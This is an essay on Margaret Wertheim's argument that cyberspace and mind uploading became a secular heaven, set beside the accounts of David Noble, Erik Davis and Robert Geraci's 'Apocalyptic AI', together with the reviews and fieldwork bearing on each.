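# Margaret Wertheim and the critique of transhumanism and the Singularity as secular religion

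## Wertheim's argument that cyberspace became a secular heaven

Margaret Wertheim is an Australian-born science writer who studied physics and mathematics and has often written about the relationship between physics and religion. In *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (1999), she argued that people who hoped to live forever inside computers were recreating the Christian heaven in technological form, without its moral demands.

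Those hopes belong to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and weak memory. The philosopher Max More founded the Extropians, a mainly Californian transhumanist group active in the 1990s. McClellan (1998), in *Log on, all ye faithful*, reported that they believed they would one day move their minds into computers and never die. This proposed copying or transfer of a mind is called mind uploading, though writers of the 1990s, including Wertheim, usually said "downloading".

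A related idea is the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Zaleski (2012), in *Synthetic immortality*, described it as a future in which superintelligent machines, or hybrids of people and machines, take charge. Hans Moravec (1986), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, linked the two ideas in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He took it as certain that machines would overtake people in every area, and he recommended uploading as the way to keep up.

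### Moravec's operation

Moravec described the transfer as a piece of surgery. It goes roughly like this:

1. The patient lies awake beside an idle computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon numbs the skull and opens it.
2. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain, without harming them, and writes a program that imitates what the clump does.
3. The program runs on a small part of the computer. Fine wires feed it the same signals that the neurons receive, so patient and surgeon can check that it responds as they do.
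4. The surgeon fits tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. The patient has a button that switches the program in and the neurons out. Pressing and releasing it should feel like nothing at all.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, takes out the idle neurons and starts on the next clump.

Eventually no brain is left to replace, and the surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one. The scenario is persuasive mainly because the replacement is gradual. The patient never loses consciousness, or even a train of thought, so it is hard to identify a moment when anyone died.

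Moravec also described a faster method, a single scan of the whole brain. He answered the objection that the scan only makes a copy and the original person dies by arguing that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the flesh carrying the pattern is "mere jelly". He called this view pattern identity, in contrast to body identity, the view that a person is a particular lump of matter. Just as a sentence printed in a thousand books is still one sentence, a person copied twice is, on his account, still one person at the instant of copying. After living apart for a year, the two copies would be two people, and killing either would be murder. But someone with a recent backup on tape who died in an accident would lose only the time since the backup.

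He thought that mind comes entirely from interacting matter, but that if it can move from one machine to another, it has "an independence and an identity apart from its machinery". He admitted that this was a kind of dualism, the division of a person into a material and an immaterial part. His headings include "Transmigration", "Afterlife" and "Soul in Abstraction". Some of that is surely a joke, but Wertheim could easily find religious vocabulary in his writing.

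### How heaven lost its place

Her explanation of why this appeals to people starts about seven hundred years ago. *Lost in Space* (Wertheim, 2014), a later essay that retells the story, describes the medieval universe as finite. The Earth sat in the middle, the planets and stars turned round it on nested spheres, and physical space ended at the outermost sphere. Medieval diagrams label what lay beyond as the Empyrean, the realm of God and the soul. Scholars of the time thought that body and soul each had a realm, and that the soul's was the more real of the two. They did not think that heaven lay a certain number of miles past the stars, and they struggled to explain what it could mean for a place to be outside space.

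Wertheim's main example is Dante's *Divine Comedy*. According to In Trust's *Virtually Heaven?*, she reads sin in Dante's afterlife as a force like gravity. It drags souls down towards Hell, and Dante sheds it as he climbs Purgatory until he is light enough for Heaven. Where a soul ends up therefore depends on how the person lived, and her later complaint about computer heavens rests on this connection.

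In Wertheim's account, painters began the change well before astronomers did. Giotto and his successors painted solid figures, all on one scale, in something like real three-dimensional space, and over three centuries of such pictures Europeans learned to see space as Euclid's geometry describes it. People then had to ask how far that space extended. Newton showed that the same force governs a falling apple and the orbiting Moon, which meant that the heavens were ordinary matter under ordinary laws. After that, people had little reason to think physical space ended anywhere, and if it was infinite, there was nowhere beyond it to put heaven. Descartes had tried to avoid this conclusion by keeping a separate realm for thought, and Newton by treating space as the medium through which God perceives the world. Their successors kept the physics but dropped both ideas.

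Wertheim blames the loss of the soul on the new idea of space, whereas historians usually blame the picture of nature as a machine. She told the radio programme On Being, in *The Grandeur and Limits of Science* (2017), that this was "the fundamental trauma at the heart of the modern Western world". In her view, later physics makes things worse. Theories of hyperspace, which add dimensions to the familiar ones, treat matter itself as curled-up space and so leave even less room for anything other than space.

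Then came cyberspace, the online world regarded as a place that people enter. Wertheim took the word from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. According to *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace*, by late 1998 the Web had more than 300 million pages and about 100 million people were going online regularly. Wertheim took the idea of cyberspace as a place seriously, arguing that when she goes online, her body stays in its chair but some part of her is in an arena with its own layout and logic. Because that arena consists of bits and bytes, she argued, no equation of motion describes a trip from one site to the next. She concluded that Westerners once again live, as medieval Christians did, in a reality with two levels.

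The last step in Wertheim's argument connects cyberspace to heaven. She told McClellan that people in the West have associated the immaterial with the spiritual for at least 3,000 years, so it should surprise nobody if they bring their spiritual hopes to an immaterial place. She also thought the timing helped. *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (2010), a blog summary of her introduction, quotes her comparison of the United States with the last days of Rome, as a society past its peak and looking for meaning.

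### The New Jerusalem, the glorified body and the cyber-soul

Wertheim found three ideas from Christian and Greek doctrine in the writing of cyberspace enthusiasts. One is the New Jerusalem, the perfect city promised in the Book of Revelation. In a passage quoted in *The pearly gates of cyberspace* (Edwards, 2000), she wrote that early Christians could look past the disorder of a failing empire to a haven of light after death, and that the promoters of cyberspace were offering much the same thing to people in a similar mood. The enthusiasts' own words supported her comparison. The architectural critic Michael Benedikt had compared cyberspace to the heavenly city, and the computer animator Nicole Stenger had suggested that it would turn everyone into angels.

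Stenger imagined virtual doubles who would stay young and beautiful for ever, and Wertheim also read these as a digital form of the glorified body. Medieval theologians insisted that the saved would have such bodies in heaven, free of decay and every mortal limit, but they struggled to say how a body could exist outside space and time.

The third is what she called the cyber-soul, the immortal self that is supposed to live on in digital form after the body dies. It depends on the belief that a person's essence lies "not in our matter but in a pattern of data", as NetLingo's *cybersoul* quotes her. That is very close to Moravec's pattern identity. She traced it back past Christianity to Pythagoras, in the sixth century BC. According to the blog post *Cyber Soul-Space* (2010), which reports from her seventh chapter, Pythagoras held that numbers were gods, that the soul was mathematical, and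 that after death it returned to the realm of number. The resemblance to the cyber-soul is fairly strong if code takes the place of number.

These pieces do not fit together perfectly. The glorified body is still a body, whereas the Pythagorean soul is well rid of one. Wertheim knew this. Orthodox Christianity, she pointed out, always affirmed the value of the flesh, and she teased the enthusiasts for wanting bodily pleasures without bodily weakness. So the heaven she describes is Christian in its scenery and in much of its promise, but its theory of the person is older and more hostile to matter. (David Noble and Erik Davis, who published on the same subject in 1997 and 1998, each put the emphasis elsewhere.)

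Moravec fits her description less neatly than Stenger does. His uploaded minds could still die if every copy were lost, though he thought enough copies would make this very unlikely. He also didn't expect individuals to last. Uploaded people would trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's lives, and "larger, communal egos" would take over. People who hope to meet dead relatives in heaven might not consider this equivalent.

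### What she welcomed and what she refused

Wertheim saw value in the internet, and much of the sixth chapter of *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* is a friendly account of MUDs, the text-based fantasy worlds in which thousands of players at a time became vampires, starship officers or talking squirrels. She compared them to Greek drama and to the Passion play at Oberammergau, and thought they gave people a safe place to try out sides of themselves. She retold the case of Robert, a student whom the sociologist Sherry Turkle had interviewed. His alcoholic father had wrecked his home life, and at one point Robert was spending more than 120 hours a week online. Then he began running a new MUD, which gave him some sense of control, and he learned there to talk about his feelings. Wertheim argued more generally that modern people lack a shared space for the mind. Psychoanalysis had brought the psyche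 back into scientific discussion, but each patient goes through it alone.

Wertheim disagreed with Turkle about how far this could go. Some of Turkle's players regarded physical life as just one more window on the screen, and one asked why the self with a body should have special standing. Wertheim answered that this self "really dies", whereas a player whose MUD character dies can make another. The physical self also gets sick, feels pain, and belongs to a network of other physical people whom it cannot shut out by logging off. She accepted that the self extends beyond the body, through letters and telephone calls as much as through the Net, but argued that a physical body has to ground it.

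Wertheim's argument about MUD characters is also an objection to uploading. Moravec presents it as an advantage that a person could be reloaded from a tape backup after an accident, but for Wertheim, being reloadable is what makes a MUD character less than a person.

Wertheim's best-known complaint is moral. "It is religion lite or salvation lite," she told McClellan in December 1998. In the Middle Ages, people believed that their fate in the next world depended on their conduct in this one, but the cyber-religious, in her view, wanted immortality, eternal youth and an end to sickness without any responsibilities. She wrote in the book that "one gets the immortality payoff of religion, but without any of the obligations." She thought even Pythagoras would have found his system spiritually bankrupt without its moral side.

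Wertheim makes two complaints. The first is that the computer, unlike heaven, has no entrance requirement. The second is about how contempt for the body affects people while they are still alive. *Cyber Soul-Space* quotes her asking why anyone would bother to help a sick friend who would be better off dead. Christian theologians valued life in the flesh partly because it ties people to communities to which they have obligations, and she feared that those who longed to leave the flesh would feel those obligations less. Her evidence was the journalist Paulina Borsook's description of Silicon Valley's libertarians as "cyber-selfish". That is suggestive, but it does not show that the wish to upload made anybody selfish. The first complaint does not need such evidence, because it is about what the doctrine contains.

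She also thought that such an endless existence would be dull. In a passage that ASU News' *Cyberspace* quotes, she wrote that one can read Dante or Shakespeare only so many times, and that there are only so many languages to learn, "and after that eternity is still forever". The Metanexus review of the book reasonably asked how she could know that one endless existence would bore people more than another. Moravec's minds could also rewrite and extend themselves, so the supply of human books would not obviously limit what they might find to do.

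The book ends hopefully. A network depends on good connections, and Wertheim thought human communities could learn from this that people who share a world are responsible for one another.

Her views do not seem to have changed much since. In *Lost in Space* she called the fantasy of mind downloading "nothing more, though a good deal less, than a technological version of Heaven". In an On Being interview recorded in January 2015, she was still delighted that people who grow up with virtual worlds would refuse pure materialism, and still troubled that the new dualism was "untethered from any notion of morality". Early enthusiasts had expected cyberspace to improve people morally, but she saw little evidence that it had. She also described the body as a human being's primary reality, and traced her sense of moral mission to her mother's Catholicism.

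### The reviews of 1999

Some early reviewers found mistakes. Broderick (1999) pointed out that Wertheim had named a computer scientist, Mike Kelly, as the founder of the Extropians. Max More, the actual founder, did not recognize Kelly's name. Broderick also thought that she chose her words carelessly and had neglected Moravec's latest work. The mistake about Kelly does not weaken her argument, but it suggests that she did not know the Extropians well.

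Broderick's larger objection was that scientists do not hold the view Wertheim attacks. Cognitive scientists study many kinds of mental space, quantum physicists use an abstract space with infinitely many dimensions, and physicists accept that evolution has produced levels of organisation well above the atom. Physics World's *Soul-searching on the Internet* (1999) gives more such examples and accuses her of having "completely ignored" them. This is unfair, because her sixth chapter lists chemists' molecular spaces, biologists' spaces of possible organisms and the phase spaces in which physicists plot the motion of galaxies, and it describes cyberspace as an emergent phenomenon, more than the sum of its parts.

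She did not ask how that list affects her history. If scientists work comfortably with so many nonphysical spaces, then "modern science left only physical space" is too strong. The narrower claim that none of these spaces is a place where a person could be still holds, although the Physics World reviewer suggested, perhaps half in jest, that a reductionist might look for the spirit in spaces like these.

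Broderick also denied that information is immaterial, since it can be copied and physical errors can turn it into gibberish. His argument is stronger than hers here. Wertheim wrote that cyberspace is not subject to the laws of physics, but a few pages later she mentioned that a crash of the host computer can wipe out an entire MUD. She can still make the weaker point that physics is useless for describing what people do online, though this is equally true of chess. Broderick's objection doesn't undermine her cultural argument, which requires only that cyberspace *seem* immaterial to the people who pin their hopes on it.

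The Physics World reviewer also wrote that Wertheim believed she had at last found the soul's true home, an idea that stunned the reviewer. The programme note for a BBC discussion, which Braggoscope's *Space in Religion and Science* (1999) reproduces, similarly has her saying that cyberspace gives people a soul. But she had called the trend "inherently problematic" in her introduction, and in the sixth chapter she denied that the self exists apart from physical space. Still, she invited the misreading by describing the silicon chip as a metaphysical gateway.

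Tofts made a more damaging criticism in *Okay, how is cyberspace like Heaven*, objecting to how Wertheim described the Middle Ages. Wertheim called the *Divine Comedy* "a genuine medieval MUD" and presented the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon as the first champion of virtual reality. When a writer describes Dante in the language of computing, some of the resemblance between Dante and computing comes from the description. Metanexus similarly joked that if engineers had named cyberspace "cyberium", she might never have written the book. Tofts also saw a contradiction between her claim that cyberspace came from nothing and her claim that it returns us to the Middle Ages, but this objection seems answerable, because a new technology can revive an old way of dividing up the world.

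Tofts criticized her sociology even more harshly. Wertheim linked the rush into cyberspace to a worldwide rise in religious feeling, and he found no research behind the link. Her quotations show that a number of prominent enthusiasts talked about cyberspace in religious terms, but not how many ordinary users felt the same. Wark (1999), in *From Plato to Porno*, an otherwise admiring column, doubted that most did, arguing that plenty of people went online to add something to this life rather than to escape it. Wertheim's own sixth chapter, with its shoppers, family photographs and emails between academics, is decent evidence for Wark's view.

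## How Noble, Davis and Wertheim differ

David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997), Erik Davis's *TechGnosis* (1998) and Wertheim's book discuss many of the same hopes, but they make different kinds of claim. Noble, a historian of technology, argued that religion drove much of Western technology. Davis, a Californian journalist and critic, described a pattern that recurs when a new way of communicating appears. Wertheim attributed the hopes to the loss of any space for the soul in the scientific picture of the world. Evidence could refute one of these accounts without refuting the other two.

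### Noble's thousand-year history

Noble had already written about corporate power and factory automation, and in *A World Without Women* (1992) he traced the male dominance of engineering to the culture of the Christian clergy. In *The Religion of Technology* he turned to what scientists and engineers believed. In a passage that *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes, he denied that technology had become "a new (secular) religion in and of itself". He meant his title "literally and historically". He thought that technology and Christianity had developed together and that religious belief still filled the technological enterprise, so he was not, strictly speaking, describing a secular religion.

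Noble's story begins in the ninth century. Until then, in Scialabba's summary (*Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*), Christians had seen the useful arts as a distraction from spiritual things or, at best, a comfort for fallen humanity. According to Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology* in the Canadian Journal of Communication, John Scotus Erigena, a philosopher at the court of Charles the Bald, taught that people had known these arts in paradise and that the Fall had obscured this knowledge. Recovering it would therefore restore part of their original likeness to God.

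This doctrine took hold in Benedictine monasteries, which had watermills, clocks and forges. In the twelfth century the monk Joachim of Fiore prophesied that the world was nearing its last age. Noble thought that Roger Bacon then combined this prophecy with the doctrine. For Bacon, inventions repaired the damage of the Fall and also prepared for the kingdom to come. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon gave science a similar purpose. He thought Protestantism would deal with the spiritual consequences of the Fall and science with the material ones.

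Noble traced the idea through Newton, the Freemasons and the Puritans to the United States, where Edward Bellamy's late nineteenth-century novels described a society perfected by machinery. Much of the vocabulary was secular by then, but Noble argued that the religious motive had survived, often without the technologists noticing, and that it still drove work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering.

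Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", describes two wishes among researchers. Some wanted to create minds or living things, as God had, and one who worked on artificial life described feeling like God. Others wanted to escape death. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, argued that someone can believe the mind arises from physical processes and still believe in survival after death, because some other material could support the mind. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?" Noble's clearest example is Moravec's idea of uploading minds, which promises both a new kind of mind and an escape from death.

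Some of the chapter's evidence is weaker than it looks. The Los Angeles Times' favourable review, *Of God and the Machine*, repeats Alan Turing's remark that people who build thinking machines are providing "mansions for the souls" that God creates. Turing made the remark in 1950 while answering the objection that only God can give a soul, and he said in the same passage that theological arguments did not impress him. The remark is a debating point and weak evidence of why he worked on computers.

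### Which came first?

The main objection to Noble is that he had the order backwards. Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, argued in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* that people wanted better tools anyway, but in a Christian culture they had to show that wanting them was godly or be suspected of worldliness or even magic. He pointed out that the horse collar, improved glassmaking and an increase in windmills all came before Joachim. He also asked what proportion of the engineers, biologists and funders shared the beliefs that Noble quoted.

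Barnes overstated the point about dates, because Noble's story starts with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim. But Erigena was a court philosopher, and his idea may not have reached anyone who built mills. Scialabba, retelling Noble's history, also allows that the theology may have changed because the horse collar and the iron plough had transformed daily life, in which case the technology came first.

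Barnes concluded that people justify technology in religious terms only in religious times. Noble's better answers to this come from the twentieth century. Moravec used headings like "Afterlife" even though he worked at a secular university, where he had little to gain from them. After landing on the Moon, Buzz Aldrin asked Mission Control for radio silence so that he could take communion from a kit his pastor had given him. He can't have been trying to justify the landing, because it had already happened.

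These cases show that some technologists had sincere religious feelings about their work, but not that those feelings caused it. The Los Angeles Times reviewer noted from Noble's own account that much of the research in spaceflight and AI grew out of military programmes. The Cold War would have been a reason to go to the Moon whatever the astronauts believed. Similarly, Stalder thought the chapter on the atomic bomb was the weakest of the four because wartime planning left little room for other motives. He also complained that Noble treated all Christians alike and ignored Max Weber, whose work on capitalism depends on the differences between churches.

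A causal claim this large needs a comparison between civilisations. The Los Angeles Times reviewer offered one, suggesting that Noble's thesis helps to explain why Europe, well behind China in about 1000, was ahead by the sixteenth century. But Noble didn't set out to make that comparison, and China's earlier lead shows that a society can be very inventive without Erigena's theology.

### Davis's recurring pattern

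Davis avoids most of these difficulties by claiming less. In *Techgnosis* (1994), the essay that introduced his term, he wrote that he did not intend "to analyze lines of influence but to invoke a network of resonances," so his comparisons do not depend on anyone having borrowed from an earlier source. One comparison involves the classical art of memory, in which speakers imagined a large building, placed a striking image in each room to stand for something they wanted to remember, and later mentally walked through the rooms to recall it all. Davis compared this with the cyberspace of Gibson's fiction, where people move through data as if through a city. He also compared the opening of *Adventure*, a 1970s text game that starts at the end of a road in a forest, with the dark wood where Dante's poem begins.

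The book applied the method to a much longer history, including the mystical hopes people attached to electricity, from Mesmer's healing to the telegraph and the telephone. Davis said in an online discussion that his argument "basically" came down to the claim that technology had not suppressed the kinds of thought that people associate with myth, magic and religion (Castellani, 2000). Davis (2020) came closer to describing a mechanism. He said that each new medium disorients people by changing how they perceive the world, and they draw on older images and stories to make sense of it.

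Davis's model was Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements whose followers saw the material world as a trap ruled by an ignorant lesser god. Each person carried a spark of light from the true God and could free it through gnosis, a sudden saving knowledge. If the spark is information and the trap is the body, this sounds a lot like uploading. But Davis used the term loosely. His 1994 essay also described an "optimist" gnosis, found in Renaissance magic, which treats the world as a map of the divine to study and use. According to First Things' *The Archetypes in the Machine*, his book distinguishes the Gnostics of antiquity from later movements that only resemble them.

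In his 2020 essay, Davis wrote Noble's kind of history, tracing the modern belief in progress to Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, and to the utopias of Rosicrucians and Freemasons. His account is close to Noble's thesis, but Davis's pattern would still hold if that thesis turned out to be wrong.

### Three explanations of the Extropians

The Extropian hope of living on as an uploaded mind shows the differences most clearly. On Noble's account, this hope continues the medieval attempt to recover humanity's likeness to God, whether or not the Extropians know it. Wertheim would say that the Extropians want a heaven because physics left no room for the old one, and that cyberspace looks like a replacement.

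Davis, who gave the Extropians a section of his book, saw in their ideas an updated Christian afterlife combined with a Gnostic impatience with the body. He told McClellan that the possibility of techgnosis was "carried within virtual technologies" and that he expected it in any highly technological society. McClellan noticed that Davis's examples were American, although Max More is British.

The three also disagree about what is wrong with the hope. Noble complained that talent and money went into escaping the human condition while basic needs went unmet, and that the salvation on offer "was never meant to be universal". Wertheim objected that the hope came with no moral obligations. Davis's objection is less clear. He told Castellani's discussion group that he cared more about how beliefs work than about whether they are true. The First Things reviewer, however, drew from his book the criticism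 that the escape would fail. Self-regulating systems develop behaviour that nobody planned, so a mind that escaped the constraints of matter would soon face those of the network.

Noble's explanation would be weakened if engineers from cultures with little Christian history pursued uploading just as eagerly, or if the records of AI projects showed only ordinary military and commercial motives. His appeal to unconscious religion makes the explanation hard to test, because he can treat a technologist who denies any religious purpose as unaware of it.

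Some cases don't fit Wertheim's explanation well. In 1929, long before the internet, the British scientist J. D. Bernal argued that people might one day have to give up their bodies to go on living, because what mattered was the brain. Moravec's surgeon moves the patient's mind into a new body, not into cyberspace. So the wish to leave the body doesn't seem to depend on a new immaterial place. Wertheim could reply that the loss happened centuries earlier and that cyberspace only made the hope more popular. That seems reasonable, but then the internet explains less than the title of her book suggests.

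Davis's network of resonances is almost impossible to refute, since a well-read person can find a resemblance between most things. The claim that people attach mystical hopes to new communications technologies is easier to test. Someone could list all such technologies, including the teleprinter and the fax machine, and check which ones attracted these hopes. Davis mostly collected cases where the hopes did appear, so his book can't show how often the pattern holds.

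### Interviews in Silicon Valley

All three writers relied heavily on published statements by prominent people. Aupers and Houtman (2005), in *‘Reality Sucks’*, used interviews from Aupers's doctoral research with computing specialists in Silicon Valley, including four Extropians. Aupers had chosen the specialists because they tended to see virtual reality as spiritual. Aupers and Houtman named Davis and Wertheim among the writers who had speculated about the spiritual possibilities of virtual worlds, and argued that these writers had noticed a real religious change.

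Many of them valued being online without a body. A programmer called Gwenny described the role-playing game *Ultima Online* as "like real life, only better", partly because she didn't have to pay rent there. Mark Pesce, who developed a language for building three-dimensional websites, said that people entering cyberspace had to create its rules and so be "the god" in it. A virtual-reality expert remembered trying to hug a colleague's online figure and passing through it, which made her think of spirits. One of the Extropians, a programmer who used the name Reason, said, "I will become a god!" Another, David Harris, imagined himself continuing inside a computer after his body had gone, faster than before and able to travel across the universe as bits.

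Aupers and Houtman called this outlook "cybergnosis" and concluded that the sacred was moving into the digital realm. (They misdated ancient Gnosticism to the third century BC, but this doesn't affect the interviews.) The study is good evidence that the people Davis described existed and said such things when asked. It can't show how common they were, because Aupers chose his interviewees for the attitude the study reports.

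Some of the mysticism that Davis attributes to technology may instead have come from California's counterculture. Many Silicon Valley pioneers, including Steve Jobs and Stewart Brand, came out of the psychedelic counterculture of the 1960s, and Aupers and Houtman cite the view that computing specialists on the East Coast cared more about practical uses. A comparison group in Boston would have helped to test this explanation.

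The results for Wertheim are mixed. The interviews support her claim that people experience cyberspace as another world, free of ordinary physical laws. René Vega, an Apple programmer, described it in almost exactly those terms. But the interviewees complained about rent, bodies, geography and gravity, and none of the complaints that Aupers and Houtman quote is about the loss of heaven. "I will become a god" also doesn't sound much like the Christian heaven, where the saved do not replace God. Noble's medieval theologians, who hoped to recover a divine likeness, are arguably a closer match, although nothing shows that Reason had them in mind.

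### What Wertheim owed to Noble and Davis

Noble and Davis both published before Wertheim, so she could have drawn on either, but the reviews and summaries of her book don't establish that she cites Noble, quotes Davis or uses his word "techgnosis". Davis and Wertheim both used Michael Benedikt's image of the heavenly city and Nicole Stenger's remark about angels, but these came from a 1991 anthology on cyberspace, edited by Benedikt, that was available to anyone writing on the subject. A reviewer in RealTime complained that Wertheim had repeated too many familiar themes of writing about cyberculture. A shared stock of quotations would explain much of the similarity, so it is safer not to assume that she borrowed from either man.

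### Davis on Dario Amodei

Davis has continued to apply his pattern to new technology, and AI has changed his tone. In *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (2023) he admitted that until late 2022 he had regarded warnings about AI and human extinction as something like Silicon Valley hype. *Cybernetic Esoterica* (Davis and Magnolia, 2026) describes people using language models to contact what they took to be gods, oracles and demons. Davis was surprised only by how mainstream this had become.

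On 21 September 2026, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Davis (2026) looked back at an earlier essay of the same name by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's essay set out how AI might improve medicine, neuroscience, economics and work. Davis credited him with "an engineer's care and an engineer's cluelessness". He also found a "soft transhumanism" in Amodei's hope that AI might end mental illness and give people many more ways to change themselves.

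Davis had declined in 2000 to judge beliefs, but he now judged this one. He wrote that he could not imagine the benefits outweighing the harms, because a tenfold or hundredfold improvement in cancer research would come with equal improvements in scams, surveillance and weapons. He thought the speed alone might overwhelm people's shared sense of reality, and compared self-improving AI to a runaway train. This is a prediction about what the technology will do, and it does not depend on the resemblance to Gnosticism.

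His method is otherwise much the same. Amodei had taken his title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan without discussing it, so Davis supplied the history. Brautigan gave the poem away in San Francisco as a sheet printed on a mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine, and Davis suggested counting the mimeograph among the poem's loving machines. He thought the poem's central question was how ironic Brautigan was being. The poem also fits the Gnostic model poorly, since it imagines computers freeing people from labour to return to nature and live among the other mammals.

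## Apocalyptic AI, the "rapture of the nerds" and Wertheim's influence

About a decade after Wertheim's book, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion then at Manhattan College, compared the same hopes with ancient texts. He used the term Apocalyptic AI for popular writing on robotics and AI that follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. An apocalypse in this sense is a text in which God reveals hidden things to a seer, often including how the present world will end. Geraci drew on the best-known example, the Book of Revelation, as well as the letters of Paul and three Jewish works, 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The last two were responses to Rome's destruction of the Jerusalem Temple in AD 70.

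### The four parts of Apocalyptic AI

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, an article, gave the ancient apocalypses three main features: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, put a divided world in front of these and so arrived at four parts. Each has a fairly clear ancient and modern example:

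1. **A divided world.** In 4 Ezra an angel explains that God made two worlds, and that the present one is passing away. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil divide mind from body, and likewise software from hardware and machine from biology. They rank the first of each pair higher, since creatures made of protein will never think as well as machines.
2. **Alienation.** Ezra complains that it would be better not to exist than to suffer without understanding why. Moravec's complaint is that people learn slowly and then die, and he thought the worst thing about a death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".
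3. **A coming perfect world.** In Revelation the New Jerusalem comes down from heaven, and there is no more death or pain. Moravec predicted a "Mind Fire", in which machine intelligence spreads across the universe, and Kurzweil described the same process as the universe waking up.
4. **People fit to live in it.** Paul told the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead would rise with imperishable bodies. Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

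The parts depend on one another. If the body is the problem with life, the new world has to be one where the body no longer matters, and people have to change before they can enter it.

Geraci (2010) added three similarities in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Both kinds of writer expect the change soon and think it is inevitable. The ancient writers thought so because it was God's plan, whereas Kurzweil relies on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, a claim that orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. Both also promise a resurrection. Moravec thought that future minds would have enough computing power to simulate the dead, and if a person is a pattern, an exact simulation of someone would be that person.

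Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears. In Moravec's scenario, robots first give people an easy life of "comfortable tribalism", and uploading comes later.

The comparison is weakest on judgement. In 4 Ezra and Revelation the new world is for the righteous, who according to 4 Ezra will be few. None of Geraci's four parts mentions judgement, presumably because Moravec and Kurzweil don't. Wertheim had complained about this gap when she said that the digital heaven came without obligations. The alienation also differs. Ezra's is about justice, since he asks why God let a wicked empire destroy his people's city, while Moravec's is about bad memory and short lives.

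Some of the modern authors fit less well than Moravec. The engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The transhumanist Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, was very friendly to Geraci's work but objected that he had put too much weight on dualism.

### Fieldwork and funding

Besides comparing texts, Geraci spent a summer talking to people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. He never met Moravec, who had retired from the university. In a 2026 Hunger for Wholeness interview, *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he recalled that Moravec had turned him down by email as "too busy making it happen". A colleague of Moravec's suggested showing up at Moravec's workplace at 11 p.m., but Geraci thought this would be rude.

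Many of the people Geraci met at the institute told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older faculty had read Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so they may not be typical, and those who had read the books did not necessarily believe them. Geraci himself thought that most Western robotics research does not depend on the promises of Apocalyptic AI.

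His other site was Second Life, an online world where users build the scenery and move around in virtual bodies. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he said he joined in 2007, after his wife, also a scholar of religion, had gone in to see whether people were building churches and found that they were. Some of the users he interviewed wanted to transfer their minds into virtual reality, he said in TheoFantastique's *Interview with Robert Geraci on the “Virtually Sacred”*. According to Prisco, he also attended a seminar in Second Life on transhumanism and religion, and watched the 2008 founding of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible.

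This is much closer to Wertheim's subject than robotics is, and it partly answers Tofts's complaint that she had no research on users. Geraci found people who were in cyberspace and hoped to stay there permanently. But people who attend transhumanist seminars in a virtual world are unusual users, so his interviews can't show how many others felt the same.

Geraci's most ambitious claim is that writers like Kurzweil gained authority by combining the comfort of religion with the prestige of science, and that this helped attract funding. Augsburg University's *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, course notes on his 2010 book, mentions his contrast between the physicist Steven Weinberg, an atheist who failed to secure money for a giant particle collider, and people making apocalyptic promises about AI, who did better. The collider would have cost billions of dollars, which is a simpler explanation,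 at least for Weinberg's failure.

He had better evidence from Washington. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, co-edited the volumes from a series of government-sponsored conferences on enhancing human abilities and co-founded the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of its nanotechnology programme, and a 2007 congressional report cited him and discussed the Singularity. In California, Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

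This shows that believers had access to people with money. Geraci went further and wrote that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. But legislators could have voted for that spending because nanotechnology could lead to better materials and electronics, without any interest in living forever. To separate the two motives, someone would have to examine what the legislators said and wrote. Noble's account of the space programme has the same difficulty.

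### Ali on race and colonialism

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, made the most searching criticism of Geraci in the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali (2019) argued that Geraci had described a Western and mostly white movement as if it belonged to everyone, and asked whom Geraci meant by "our" in the phrase "our traditionally religious concerns".

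The first of Ali's two objections was about the body. Geraci had noticed that advocates of Apocalyptic AI want a purified body, free of its humanness, but he had not asked what this means when skin is one of the main markers of race. Ali cited work on how colonial thought linked some people with reason and others with mere bodies. If that is right, a plan to keep the mind and discard the body has a racial history that Moravec doesn't mention in his surgeon scenario.

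The second objection was about Islam. Geraci cited Noble on the role of technology in the war against the Antichrist but never said who the Antichrist was. For Joachim of Fiore, the monk in Noble's account who prophesied a last age, one candidate was Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders. Columbus later shared Joachim's expectations and hoped to free Jerusalem. So the tradition that Geraci treated as theology was also about fighting particular people.

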